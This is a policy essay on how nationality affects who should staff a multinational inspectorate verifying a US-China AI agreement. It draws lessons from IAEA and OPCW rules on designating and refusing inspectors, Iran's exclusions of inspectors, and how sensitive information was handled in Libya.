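# Staffing multinational AI inspectorates with nationals of rival states

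## Why an inspector's nationality matters

Governments that sign an arms control agreement usually want to check that the other parties keep it. They do part of this from a distance, using satellites and intelligence services. For the rest, they rely on inspectors who visit sites such as factories, military bases and laboratories and report what they find. An agreement's inspectors make up its inspectorate, and the state whose sites they visit is the inspected state. An agreement to limit or regulate advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would probably need an inspectorate too, and its two most important parties would be the United States and China.

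Inspectors remain citizens of their home countries, whose governments can prosecute them, promote them, end their careers or pressure their relatives. Many inspectors will also feel loyal to those governments without being pressured. American officials would therefore suspect that a Chinese engineer inspecting an American data centre reports to Chinese intelligence, and Chinese officials would suspect the same of an American inspecting theirs. Excluding both nationalities would not necessarily solve the problem, because the remaining inspectors would also come from countries with their own interests, and each rival would have to rely on foreigners to catch the other cheating.

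### What the inspectors would see

Developers build an AI model from data, algorithms (the code that turns data into a working model) and computing hardware, mostly specialised chips in large data centres. Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that hardware is the easiest of these to govern. Chips are physical and finite in number, whereas a state can hardly prove that it has kept no copy of a file. An agreement could cap the number of chips, limit the size of a training run (the long computation that creates a model), forbid some kinds of research, or require safety tests before release. The inspectors' work, and the secrets they could learn from it, would differ considerably from rule to rule. The table orders the main tasks from least to most revealing.

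| Task | What the inspector sees | What a rival could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips in a data centre | Layout of the building, number and type of chips, how cables join them | Where a state keeps its computing power, and how much it has |
| Checking records of training runs | When the chips ran, for how long, on how large a job | The pace and scale of a development programme |
| Running or watching safety tests | The model's answers and scores | What the model can do, and where its safeguards fail |
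| Reading research logs | Experiments, results, plans | Which ideas worked, and which a competitor need not bother to try |
| Reading code, training data and staff messages | The methods themselves, and the reasons behind them | Enough to copy the work |

The top row is the best supported. Harack and colleagues argue that inspectors who walk through a data centre using only their senses will learn almost nothing beyond what they came to check. They add that inspectors worked in much more sensitive places under the American–Soviet missile treaties. This seems right for an ordinary commercial site, with two reservations. First, as the same study concedes, armed forces that depend on AI chips will not want an adversary to know where all the chips are. Second, the argument covers only what inspectors can see and hear. An inspector who can touch the equipment could also leave something behind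 in it, which is a reason to escort all inspectors and search their tools, whatever their nationality.

The world already has millions of AI chips, and Harack and colleagues consider it infeasible for people to inspect them all at short intervals. They would use human visits to confirm the hardware when a data centre comes under the agreement, to recheck small parts of it after maintenance or a complaint, and to make random checks that require someone on site.

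The work at the bottom of the table is different in kind. Harack and colleagues describe algorithms as potentially "extremely sensitive information", and they use a separate word, assessor, for a person who judges compliance by examining code, data or models inside a tightly controlled facility. Controls on paper and devices offer limited protection here, since a good engineer can memorize the main idea of an algorithm. The order of the middle rows is debatable, because a test of how well a model breaks into computer networks might well expose more than a log of failed experiments. Some proposals go beyond the table to whole-lab inspection, in which inspectors may look at everything a laboratory does.

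### Transparency against security

To show that it is complying, a state has to let others see things, some of which may weaken it. Harack and colleagues, drawing on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, regard this trade-off as the central political challenge for some AI agreements. The harm depends on how sensitive the information is and how much inspectors see beyond the question they came to answer. It also depends on what the rival's spies already know, since a visit does no harm if they have already found out everything it could reveal. Visits to data centres could reveal a lot that a rival doesn't know, because a satellite image shows a data centre's rough size but very little about what the chips inside are computing.

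The trade-off has blocked agreements before. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal system of verification, and Harack and colleagues say one of the main reasons is that inspectors would have had to look deep into the civilian biotechnology industry, including its trade secrets. Negotiators try to ease the trade-off through managed access, rules that let inspectors answer their question while the host hides what they do not need to see. In nuclear weapons inspections, a host may shroud an object, and inspectors may weigh it or measure it from outside instead of looking at it. Negotiators would still have to devise equivalents for AI hardware.

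A state can easily prove that it has a capability by demonstrating it, but proving that no secret training run exists anywhere is much harder. Unsatisfied inspectors will naturally ask to see more, which tends to move their requests down the table towards the sensitive end. Chip counts help, because every chip that inspectors can tie to permitted work leaves fewer for forbidden work. They help less if a state makes chips in secret, and hardly at all against forbidden research that needs few chips. In those cases the inspectors will want the logs and the code.

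### Leaks, false clearances and false accusations

An inspector can fail in three ways: by leaking secrets learned on site to a government or a company, by reporting compliance where there is a violation (a false clearance), or by reporting a violation where there is none (a false accusation). Either kind of wrong report can be an honest mistake. Nationality matters mainly for deliberate failures and for whether people believe the report.

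The risk of leaks is greatest with a rival national, an inspector who is a citizen of the inspected state's main competitor, because the government that most wants the secrets also has the most power over the inspector. The risk is smallest with a citizen of the inspected state, but such a person could still sell one laboratory's methods to another company at home, and a foreign service can recruit them as it recruits any insider. The risk with a third-country national, who is a citizen of neither rival, falls somewhere in between and depends on the country. Chinese officials, for example, may see a citizen of a close American ally as little different from an American. Both rivals' intelligence services will want to recruit inspectors from neutral countries. Neither rival is likely to know much about these inspectors' past, which makes it harder to vet them, that is, to check their background,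 loyalties and vulnerabilities before they get access.

The order is nearly reversed for false clearance. An inspector who finds a violation in their own country has to accuse their own government or one of its leading companies, and then return home. Few people would want to do that, and few foreigners would put much trust in a clean report from someone in that position. A rival national has good reason to look hard, unless they have been bribed or blackmailed or, less obviously, their government knows about a violation and prefers silence because it wants the agreement to survive. Third-country nationals have little motive to hide anything, but their governments may depend on trade with the inspected state and may not want them to start a dispute with it.

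False accusation is mostly a concern with rival nationals, who might invent a violation to damage a competitor, give their government an excuse to leave the agreement, or bring about a second, more intrusive visit. Citizens of the inspected state would seldom do this unless they had a grudge against a particular company. For third-country nationals, the risk depends on their home country's alliances. Even when a rival national reports a real violation, the inspected government can dismiss the finding as politically motivated.

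Mixing nationalities in a team helps prevent false reports but not leaks. Suppose an American and a Chinese inspector visit a Chinese laboratory together and both must sign the report. The American can refuse to sign a false clearance, and the Chinese inspector can refuse to sign a false accusation, though they will deadlock when they honestly disagree. Neither can stop the other from remembering what they read. A leak takes only one person, so each person added to the team may improve the report but also adds another way for secrets to get out. Leaks are also harder to remedy than disputed reports, because another visit can settle a dispute but nobody can take back an algorithm once a rival has it.

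Inspectors from a rival state are most useful where there is little to steal, such as in a hall full of chips. Their suspicion is valuable there, and they can do little harm with what they remember. If the same inspectors saw a laboratory's code, they could leak it and do the inspected state more damage than the agreement is worth to it.

### Who sends the inspectors

Past agreements have organised inspections in two main ways. In party-on-party inspection, each state sends its own citizens to check the other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under their missile treaties. Between two rivals, every visiting inspector is therefore openly a rival national. In treaty-body inspection, the staff of an international organisation make the visits, and they are supposed to serve the organisation whatever their nationality.

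An inspector's nationality comes up twice in a treaty body, first at recruitment and later at designation, when an inspector already on staff is approved to work in a particular state. A government might accept that the organisation employs its rival's citizens, even many of them, as long as none of them visits its own sites. The organisation can therefore employ people of many nationalities but send teams drawn from far fewer. An inspector may also be on secondment, which means that a government has lent its employee to the organisation, often while still paying the salary. The inspector then has two employers, one of which may be the rival.

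The best available count of how often states have chosen each model comes from the Alva Myrdal Centre, a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University in Sweden. In April 2026 it brought together about 60 arms control professionals, researchers and students to work on its datasets for two days. Two of the resulting papers, *Who Watches?* by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues and *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, examine who does the inspecting. Both analyse the same 99 verification mechanisms (separate arrangements for checking compliance) from agreements dating from 1959 to 2015. Chennery and colleagues count 31 agreements and Andersson Sundén and colleagues count 33, and neither team explains the difference. It matters little, because both calculate their percentages from mechanisms and the percentages match.

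Of the 61 mechanisms in bilateral agreements, 58 (95%) are party-on-party. Of the 38 in multilateral agreements, 53% are party-on-party, 26% are carried out by a body the treaty established, and 21% by an existing outside organisation. Andersson Sundén and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of parties. Two states can inspect each other, but a hundred cannot easily arrange for every state to inspect all the others. The 95% is a weaker precedent than it looks, because one treaty can contain many mechanisms and the 58 therefore reflect far fewer than 58 independent decisions.

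Institutional bodies, however, carried out most of the recorded challenge inspections, the short-notice visits that follow when one state accuses another. They account for only 21% of all the mechanisms in the data but for 9 of the 13 challenge verifications. Chennery and colleagues, who compiled the count, take this as a sign that institutional credibility matters most when relations are hostile. Andersson Sundén and colleagues make a similar case for multilateral treaties in general, arguing that a state finds it harder to dismiss a neutral secretariat's findings as politically motivated. Thirteen cases is a small sample, though, and a right to challenge is useful only if states use it. States have tended not to when the violator is backed by a great power, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe, and the United States and China are great powers themselves. To spare any government from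 having to make the accusation, Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual patterns of chip use trigger an inspection automatically.

The two teams draw different advice from the same data. Chennery and colleagues would begin with bilateral arrangements in which governments oversee laboratories, and prepare an international inspectorate for later. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think bilateral exchanges will not be enough and want a purpose-built organisation. They also point to pay, an obstacle that has little to do with loyalty. By their figures, inspectors at the existing nuclear and chemical weapons bodies earn roughly $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI development may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. An inspectorate will therefore struggle to hire people who can read a laboratory's code, and more so if it excludes Americans and Chinese,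 who probably make up much of the field.

### Where the United States and China stand

As of early December 2026, the United States and China have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of accidents, but they have no agreement on inspections. In September they held the first AI dialogue within their regular trade consultations, China's commerce ministry announced in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After a summit in Washington later that month, they established a standing dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which uses the administration's preferred name for AI, "super intelligence". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said that the next round would deal with sharing methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US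 and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). As of mid-November, the governments had not publicly said who would staff even the incident channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they wanted humans involved in any military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). President Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without saying what they were, and the official Chinese account had only one line on the subject. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, found this unsurprising given how little the two sides trust each other. At the same gathering, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation of AI (EconoTimes,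 *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026), so for now a treaty body is a more distant prospect than a bilateral arrangement. The two presidents plan to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

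## The IAEA: international staff whom each state may refuse

Governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957 to promote civilian nuclear energy and to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The agency calls these checks safeguards. No single country can veto the hiring of an inspector, but each country can refuse to have any inspector designated to work there, even if it objects only because the inspector is effective.

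### Hiring

Article VII of the agency's founding treaty, the Statute, sets the rules on staff. Above all, the agency must seek people of the highest efficiency, technical competence and integrity. Among people who meet that standard, it should consider what each member state contributes to the agency and recruit from as many parts of the world as it can. Staff may not seek or accept instructions from anyone outside the agency, and member states promise not to try to influence them.

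The Statute sets no national quotas and bars no nationality. The agency has roughly 2,500 staff from more than 100 countries, and around 300 of them are inspectors. Americans, Russians and Chinese work in the same offices in Vienna. Some governments also lend the agency specialists, whom it calls cost-free experts.

The promise of independence is hard to enforce. The agency can dismiss an inspector it catches taking orders from home, but it can't stop a government from giving them. Its terms of employment also weaken inspectors' independence. Professional staff normally serve for no more than seven years, so an inspector in mid-career has to think about the next job, which will often be in a ministry or laboratory at home. An AI inspectorate could offer lifelong careers instead, but engineers who had spent twenty years away from AI development would probably no longer understand what they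 were inspecting.

### The dispute of 1960 and 1961

The Statute left open whether inspectors had to be the agency's own employees, and governments argued about it before the agency had done much inspecting. Two rival proposals came before its Board of Governors, the group of member states that supervises the agency between its annual conferences. Both appear in *The Agency's Inspectors* (IAEA, 1960), a memorandum from the Board to member states.

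One proposal allowed only regular officials of the agency to inspect. Under the other, the agency's Director General would select inspectors with the Board's approval so that they broadly represented the member states, including suppliers and recipients of nuclear material. If the inspected country or a country that had supplied the material or special equipment asked, the team also had to include "an inspector or inspectors designated by such countries".

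Suppose Canada had supplied uranium to India through the agency. Canada could have put a Canadian on the team that checked how India used it, and India could have added an Indian. As on a mixed American and Chinese team, each could have guarded against the other's bias. But both would have owed their place to a government. The Canadian could have taken home what they learned about Indian industry, and the Indian could have warned the plant's managers what the team was looking for.

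The memorandum names no sponsor for either proposal. The best clue to who wanted the right to add inspectors comes from its opponents. On 15 and 16 December 1960, officials from Australia, Canada, France, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States met secretly in London, with Belgian observers, to agree on a common line before the next Board meeting. According to the minutes, now at the National Security Archive (1960) in Washington, South Africa's representative wanted the West to stand firm on the question and favoured using only regular officials. He also linked the question to the Geneva negotiations on a nuclear test ban, where the Soviet Union and the West were arguing over the nationality of inspection staff.

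The proposal therefore probably came from outside the Western group, most likely from the Soviet Union or one of its allies, though India is also a candidate. The US Atomic Energy Commission's *Report of the United States Delegation to the Fourth Regular Session* (1961) records that the Soviet Union and India both attacked the whole safeguards system at the agency's conference that autumn. The Soviet Union charged that Western countries wanted to use the agency to control and supervise nuclear science elsewhere. A government that believed this would naturally want one of its own citizens on any inspection team it received.

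The Western officials wanted neutrals in the inspectorate, not only their own people. The British wanted its director to come from a neutral country. They listed Sweden, Switzerland, Finland and Yugoslavia and, "more doubtfully", Burma, Mexico, Iraq, Indonesia, Morocco and Tunisia, but thought that only a European neutral was likely to have a suitably qualified candidate. The Canadians hoped to keep East and West from each feeling that they needed their own citizens in the inspectorate. They suggested a very small staff of two or three European neutrals, one Asian, perhaps from India or Indonesia, and one Latin American, perhaps from Argentina or Brazil.

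Neutrality in the Cold War was a poor guide to whether a country had an interest in nuclear secrets. Sweden, Switzerland and Yugoslavia were all exploring nuclear weapons at about that time. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, Iraq later ran a secret weapons programme, and Argentina and Brazil built secret enrichment plants. South Africa, which was helping to plan the inspectorate, later built six bombs. An AI inspectorate staffed by third-country nationals would run a similar risk, because many of the countries with enough engineers to staff it also have AI companies that want to catch up.

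In 1960 the Board postponed a decision and said it would not consider its work on the inspectorate complete until it had made one. It returned to the question in April and June 1961. IAEA's *The Agency's Inspectorate* (1961) records that on 29 June the Board decided that the Director General would appoint the Inspector General and all professional staff of the inspection division as agency officials, once the Board had approved them.

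Supporters of a staff-only inspectorate won the main point, and no government gained a right to add its own inspectors to a team. Their opponents kept their demand that the Board approve each inspector, so a candidate must satisfy a committee of governments before any individual state considers whether to admit them.

### How a state accepts or refuses an inspector

Under Article XII of the IAEA's Statute, the agency designates inspectors "after consultation" with the state concerned, which suggests that the agency has the last word. The guide that the Board brought into effect in 1961 gave states more power. The Director General would tell a state the proposed inspector's name, nationality and grade, and certify their qualifications in writing. The state then had 30 days to decide whether to accept the inspector. It could also object at any later time, and the Director General would have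 to propose somebody else.

The guide's provisions became binding only when a state and the agency wrote them into an agreement. Most agreements now follow a later IAEA model, INFCIRC/153. It is the basis for agreements with non-nuclear-weapon states that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Paragraph 9 requires the agency to "secure the consent" of the state to each designation. Paragraph 85 repeats the 30-day procedure, and only someone the state has accepted may become an inspector there. If the state later asks the agency to withdraw a designation, the agency must do so, and the state does not have to give a reason.

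The Model Additional Protocol of 1997 (INFCIRC/540), a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors wider access, changed the default. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) traces the protocol's origins to the review of safeguards that followed the exposure of Iraq's violations in 1991. Under Article 11, the agency notifies the state when the Board has approved an inspector, and the designation takes effect unless the state rejects that person within three months.

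| | Guide of 1961 | INFCIRC/153 | Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the state to answer | 30 days | 30 days | Three months |
| If the state does not answer | No designation | No designation | The inspector is designated |
| Objection after designation | At any time | At any time | At any time |
| Remedy for repeated refusals | Director General may refer them to the Board | Board considers them | The same as under INFCIRC/153 |

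The change matters most where a government is slow or disorganised, or prefers not to refuse anybody openly. It makes much less difference where a government is determined to refuse an inspector, because a letter is enough to do so. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (2021), an American non-profit organisation, says that states under the protocol agree to accept the agency's designations. They keep the right, however, to reject any individual.

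A state can also use visas to keep an inspector out. INFCIRC/153 requires states to issue them "as quickly as possible", which leaves room for delay. The Additional Protocol entitles inspectors to multiple-entry visas valid for at least a year. An AI agreement would need a similar rule, particularly if inspectors had to arrive at short notice.

INFCIRC/153 also requires the agency to name the inspectors in its advance notice of an inspection, which must usually arrive between 24 hours and a week beforehand. This gives the host's security services time to look into the inspectors and to work out from their specialities what they are likely to ask about. The agency may make some routine inspections without notice, but only with inspectors whom the state has already accepted.

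INFCIRC/153 provides one remedy if a state abuses its right to refuse inspectors. If repeated refusals would impede inspections, the Director General can take the matter to the Board "with a view to appropriate action". The text does not define "repeated" or "appropriate action". A state can therefore refuse quite a few people before it runs any legal risk, and even then the outcome depends on how other governments vote.

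The rules also allow a state to consider nationality. The United States, usually the agency's strongest supporter, bars some nationals by law from taking part in IAEA inspections on its territory. It could therefore hardly object in principle if China excluded Americans from an AI inspectorate's visits.

### Refusals by Iraq and Iran

Roger Richter, an American who had just resigned as an IAEA inspector, brought the problem to public attention in June 1981, shortly after Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor. He told a US Senate committee that the agency's inspections could not be relied on to reveal a weapons programme in Iraq, partly because Iraq had accepted inspectors from only a few countries.

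Iraq was entitled to do this, and the claim is plausible. But Richter was arguing against the whole system, and his testimony does not establish that inspectors of other nationalities would have found more. The later history suggests that the limits on where inspectors could go were a bigger weakness. Iraq did some of its secret weapons work at Tuwaitha, a site that inspectors visited regularly, in buildings they had no routine right to enter, whatever their nationality. The United Nations commissions that searched for Iraq's weapons after 1991 had much wider access and recruited their staff differently.

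Iran offers much better evidence of what refusal does, because it has repeatedly used its powers and explained why. Its safeguards agreement follows the INFCIRC/153 model and has been in force since 15 May 1974, according to the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (1974). Iran signed an Additional Protocol in 2003 but never ratified it. It applied the protocol voluntarily from 2003 to 2006 and again from 2016 until February 2021, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research organisation. At other times it has had only its obligations under the safeguards agreement.

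Iran barred 38 inspectors in January 2007, a month after the UN Security Council first imposed sanctions over the country's nuclear programme. The agency answered that it still had enough inspectors designated for Iran to do its work, but this left open how much the 38 had known.

The next dispute was over two individual inspectors and their reports. Iran objected to both in a letter to the agency on 10 June 2010. Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's nuclear programme, accused them of filing false reports, according to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster. A foreign ministry spokesman claimed that Iran had the right to reject inspectors because of their previous activities. Salehi also pointed out that Iran had accepted the replacements the agency offered.

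In *Inspectors in Iran* (2010), the IAEA expressed full confidence in its inspectors' professionalism and impartiality and insisted that its 31 May report on Iran was "fully accurate". In a later report, it complained that Iran's objections to certain inspectors were complicating its work.

Outsiders could not easily judge who was right, which is a weakness in the procedure. A state needs some way to complain if it believes an inspector has made a false accusation, but the IAEA's rules let it remove the inspector without proving anything. Other inspectors will notice, and a few may become more cautious about what they write, even if the state accepts a replacement. An AI inspectorate could let a state exclude people before they start work but require it to prove misconduct before removing somebody who has already reported on it.

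In its 2015 nuclear deal with the United States, China, Russia and three European powers, Iran obtained explicit recognition that it could discriminate between inspectors by nationality. It agreed to let the agency designate 130 to 150 inspectors and to "generally" accept people from countries with which it had diplomatic relations. Iran had no diplomatic relations with the United States, so the American government had agreed to a verification system from which Iran could exclude Americans.

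This is probably the closest precedent in the agency's history for two hostile states accepting inspectors who are citizens of neither. The United States gave up a place on the inspection teams, but it still had a seat on the Board, its own satellites and spies, and allies whose citizens could serve. China would have most of these advantages under an AI agreement, though it would have fewer close allies with the relevant engineers. The precedent is also one-sided, since Iran was not inspecting the United States.

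In September 2023, Iran withdrew the designations of several more inspectors. They specialized in enrichment, which turns natural uranium into reactor fuel or, taken further, bomb material. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, reported that Iran had removed about a third of the core group of the agency's most experienced inspectors for the country. Rafael Grossi, the Director General, called the decision "disproportionate and unprecedented" and said it directly and severely harmed inspections, but he conceded that the safeguards agreement formally permitted it.

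Iran had barred many more people in 2007, so "unprecedented" seems inaccurate. Grossi's stronger point was about expertise. The agency can replace an inspector within weeks, but the replacement will not remember how a plant looked two years earlier or know which explanations its managers have given.

A state can make inspections much less effective by refusing a few well-chosen inspectors. Suppose that 12 inspectors are designated for a country, that four of them would recognise a certain way of hiding enriched uranium, and that the agency sends two of the 12, picked at random, on each visit. The chance that neither would recognise the trick is 8/12 × 7/11, or about 42%, so the team would catch it about 58% of the time. If the state refuses three of the four experts and the agency replaces them with capable generalists, there are still 12 inspectors, but the chance that the remaining expert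 is on the team is only 2 in 12, or about 17%. In practice the agency would send its last expert to the most suspicious sites, which would help, but that expert could not cover every site.

The problem would be worse in AI, where fewer people may be able to tell a genuine training record from a doctored one. A large reserve of specialists would help. An inspectorate could also keep its most expert staff at headquarters, where no state could refuse them, to analyse what generalists bring back. The IAEA already does much of its analysis in Vienna. But analysts can only work with what the inspectors on site thought to record.

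Iran's explanation in 2023 had little to do with how the inspectors had behaved. The foreign ministry's spokesman, Nasser Kanaani, accused the United States, Britain, France and Germany of abusing the Board for political purposes and called on the agency to stay neutral. He cited Article 9 of Iran's safeguards agreement, which contains the right to object. A few days earlier, the four countries had initiated a statement, signed by 62 member states, that accused Iran of failing to keep its safeguards commitments.

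Nationality seems to have determined which inspectors Iran removed. All of them were French or German, according to *IAEA Inspectors Whose Designation Was Withdrawn by Iran Are French, German*, a report by Tasnim, an Iranian news agency with ties to the Revolutionary Guards. If that is right, Iran punished two governments by removing international officials who were not supposed to represent them. Staff from third countries could face the same treatment in an AI inspectorate. China might remove a Dutch inspector because the Netherlands had restricted exports of chipmaking machines, and the United States might remove a Brazilian or Indian inspector after a quarrel with that inspector's government.

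A much more serious break followed in June 2025. On 12 June the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and the next day Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear and military sites. The United States joined on 22 June. Iranian officials accused the agency of bias and of preparing the ground for the attacks, which Grossi denied. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation, and the agency's remaining inspectors left the country on 4 July. Some returned in late August, when the Bushehr power reactor was due for refuelling, but their return did not restore regular access to the bombed enrichment plants.

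By then, objections to particular inspectors had become secondary. Iran feared that anything inspectors recorded about the surviving material and equipment would help its enemies choose targets. Changing the inspectors' nationalities could do little to ease that fear, because their reports would still go to Vienna and from there to governments that included the attackers. The same fear could arise over AI if either rival thought the other might one day attack its data centres.

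### What inspectors may do with what they learn

The IAEA's safeguards system of the 1960s, reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), forbids staff to disclose commercial or industrial secrets or other confidential information, except to the Director General and to colleagues whom the Director General authorises to receive it because their safeguards duties require it. INFCIRC/153 places a similar duty on the agency itself. The Additional Protocol goes further and requires a "stringent regime", approved and periodically reviewed by the Board, with rules for handling information, conditions of employment and procedures for suspected breaches.

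INFCIRC/153 also limits the agency to collecting the minimum information it needs. A state can insist that inspectors study especially sensitive design information on the state's own premises. The documents then need not be sent to Vienna, provided inspectors can come back and examine them again. This approach would suit AI well, because inspectors could read a laboratory's code on the laboratory's own machines with no means of copying it, although they would still remember the main ideas.

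The rules allow some information to pass to other governments. The agency may give its Board specific information about safeguards in a state, but only as far as the agency needs to in order to carry out its responsibilities. The Board's members are governments, and the United States and China have both long had seats. A state that kept every rival national out of its facilities could therefore still have some of what inspectors found there presented to its rival. The founders of an AI inspectorate with a similar board would need to decide whether members saw the evidence for a finding or only the finding.

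The Western officials who met in London in 1960 had also discussed who should pay if an inspector leaked a secret. Swiss and Dutch delegates had argued at that year's conference that the agency should accept some liability for losses its inspectors caused. South Africa's representative wanted to extend this liability to leaks and thought insurance could cover it. He also saw the liability as a further reason to use only regular officials, presumably because the agency could hardly take responsibility for people it did not employ.

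Others at the meeting doubted that this could work. A company seeking compensation would have to prove that a disclosure had occurred, that an agency inspector was responsible, and that it had caused the loss. An insurer would find the risk too vague to price. The Canadians thought that the Statute and staff regulations already did all that rules could do, which left only the question of compensation when the rules failed.

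These objections are still as strong as they were. If a Chinese laboratory adopted a training method that an American company had developed in secret, an inspector might have leaked it, but a hacker or former employee might equally have done so, or the laboratory might have discovered it independently. The American company would suspect the inspector anyway. An AI inspectorate might do better with a compensation fund that paid without full proof, though companies would then be tempted to blame inspectors for every secret they lost.

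Punishing a spy is also difficult, because inspectors need legal immunity for their official acts. Without it, a government could arrest them for doing their work, but it also makes it harder for the inspected state to prosecute an inspector who spies. The Director General can waive the immunity and the agency can dismiss the inspector, but the agency has no courts or prisons. Any criminal trial would have to take place in a national court, perhaps in the country that had received the secret.

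### Who may look at a bomb design

Ordinary confidentiality rules are too weak for information about nuclear weapon design. Under the NPT, five states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) may have nuclear weapons but promise not to help others make them, and the remaining members promise not to seek such help. An inspector from one of those remaining countries who studied a bomb design in detail would learn what the treaty is supposed to keep from spreading.

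The agency faced this difficulty in Libya. In December 2003 Libya announced that it would give up a secret weapons programme, and it handed over drawings of a nuclear weapon bought from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. The agency put the drawings under seal, and in January 2004 an American aircraft took them to the United States. The agency used specialists from nuclear-weapon states to examine the drawings. Staff from other countries could still work on the rest of the case, such as tracing the uranium and the centrifuges.

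South Africa is a less clear example. In March 1993 its president, F. W. de Klerk, revealed that the country had built and dismantled six bombs. The agency added weapons experts from nuclear-weapon states to the team checking that the programme had ended and that no bomb material was missing. South Africa had already destroyed many of the design documents, so there was less to keep from the other inspectors. The agency did match people to the work partly by nationality, but this does not prove that a formal rule kept everyone else away from design information.

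This kind of division works only if specialists can share a conclusion without sharing the evidence. An expert can tell the rest of the team that a drawing shows a workable weapon, or that it does not match the state's account, while keeping the dimensions and materials secret. The others have to take the expert's word. In Libya that was fairly easy to accept, because the government had already confessed and no one had much reason to lie. A Chinese company accused of illegal AI research would be less willing to trust an American specialist who could not show the proof to anyone neutral.

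Another reason for the nuclear rule is that people from nuclear-weapon states already know how to build a bomb, so they would learn little from a crude foreign design. American and Chinese AI experts are in a similar position with some dangerous information. If a safety test showed how a model could help someone make a biological weapon, it would be sensible to show the details only to people from countries that already had the expertise. This reasoning does not apply to the methods a company uses to train its best model, because the people most able to understand them work for its competitors.

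## The OPCW: one list of inspectors for every member state

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and obliges states to destroy any they have. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, sends inspectors to watch the destruction and to visit chemical plants that could make such weapons. Its 193 member states include the United States, China and Russia, so it has spent nearly thirty years sending one international staff into the industrial sites of rival powers. All the members meet at a yearly Conference, a 41-member Executive Council supervises the work in between, and a Director-General runs the staff, known as the Technical Secretariat.

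Like the IAEA, the OPCW lets each state refuse individual inspectors. But a government has to object to keep an inspector out, and it can no longer object to anyone on an inspection team once it has received notice of the inspection.

### Acceptance by silence

The procedure is in Part II of the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. The Secretariat sends every member state a list of proposed inspectors with their names, nationalities, ranks, qualifications and professional experience. Each government must acknowledge the list immediately and then has 30 days to reject anyone on it in writing, with or without a reason. Everyone it does not reject counts as designated for that state. A rejected inspector cannot work on that state's territory but can still work elsewhere.

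Under the IAEA's INFCIRC/153 agreements, an inspector cannot work in a state that has not responded to the inspector's proposed appointment. The same rule would be very cumbersome for the OPCW. Eleven new inspectors completed their training in the year to July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). If each needed the consent of all 193 members, the Secretariat would have to collect 2,123 acceptances before all eleven could work everywhere. Under the OPCW's current rules, the Secretariat needs only an acknowledgement from each state, though a government that was slow to send one could delay the start of the 30 days.

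This default of treating silence as acceptance, like the same rule in the IAEA's Additional Protocol, would do little to restrain the United States or China. It might help more with the smaller parties to an AI agreement that host large data centres.

For the two rivals, the limits on later objections would matter more. A state may object at any time to an inspector it has accepted, but the objection takes effect only 30 days after the Secretariat receives it. Suppose Chinese officials learn on Monday that a team arriving on Wednesday includes a specialist they want to keep out. The OPCW's rules would require them to admit the specialist, and an objection would affect only later visits. The delay also stops a government that expects an inspection from quickly removing the best people from its list.

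Over a longer period, a state could still exclude the experts it feared, as Iran did with the IAEA's enrichment specialists. The Director-General must take the matter to the Executive Council if they believe refusals leave too few inspectors or otherwise hamper the Secretariat's work. The IAEA's equivalent rule refers to repeated refusals, whereas at the OPCW refusing one key inspector might be enough to trigger a referral. The annex does not specify what the Council should then do, and the Council needs a two-thirds majority of its members for any substantive decision.

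Visas are another weak point. States must give inspectors multiple-entry visas valid for at least two years. The OPCW reported that by the end of May 2025, 144 states (75%) had issued or promised such visas or did not require one. Another 29 issued visas for a year or less, and 20 had not answered or had sent information that did not apply to inspectors. In 2021 Syria refused a visa to the leading technical expert on the team examining its declaration of chemical weapons. Sending the team without that expert would have shown Syria that it could choose who examined it. The Secretariat refused to do so, and face-to-face consultations in Syria stopped for well over a year.

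The single list also creates a security risk that the annex does not address. Every member's intelligence service can obtain the name and career history of every inspector. This helps governments vet the inspectors who will visit their sites, but a foreign service can also use it to choose whom to recruit. An AI agreement with few parties could reduce this risk by circulating the list less widely.

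### Who may join a challenge inspection

In routine inspections, OPCW inspectors visit sites that states have declared. Any member may also request a challenge inspection of any other member, in which the team may go to any facility, "declared or undeclared", in the words of the Center for Nonproliferation Studies.

Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* bars citizens of both the requesting state and the inspected state from the inspection team. If the United States accused China, the inspectors would all come from other countries. The general rules on designating inspectors contain no such ban, so the OPCW excludes both rivals' citizens specifically when relations between them are likely to be worst.

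The Director-General draws the team from a special list of inspectors, chosen from the routine staff with as wide a geographical spread as possible. States can also reject names on this list under the same 30-day procedure. A government therefore has two chances to exclude a person, both before it knows of any accusation.

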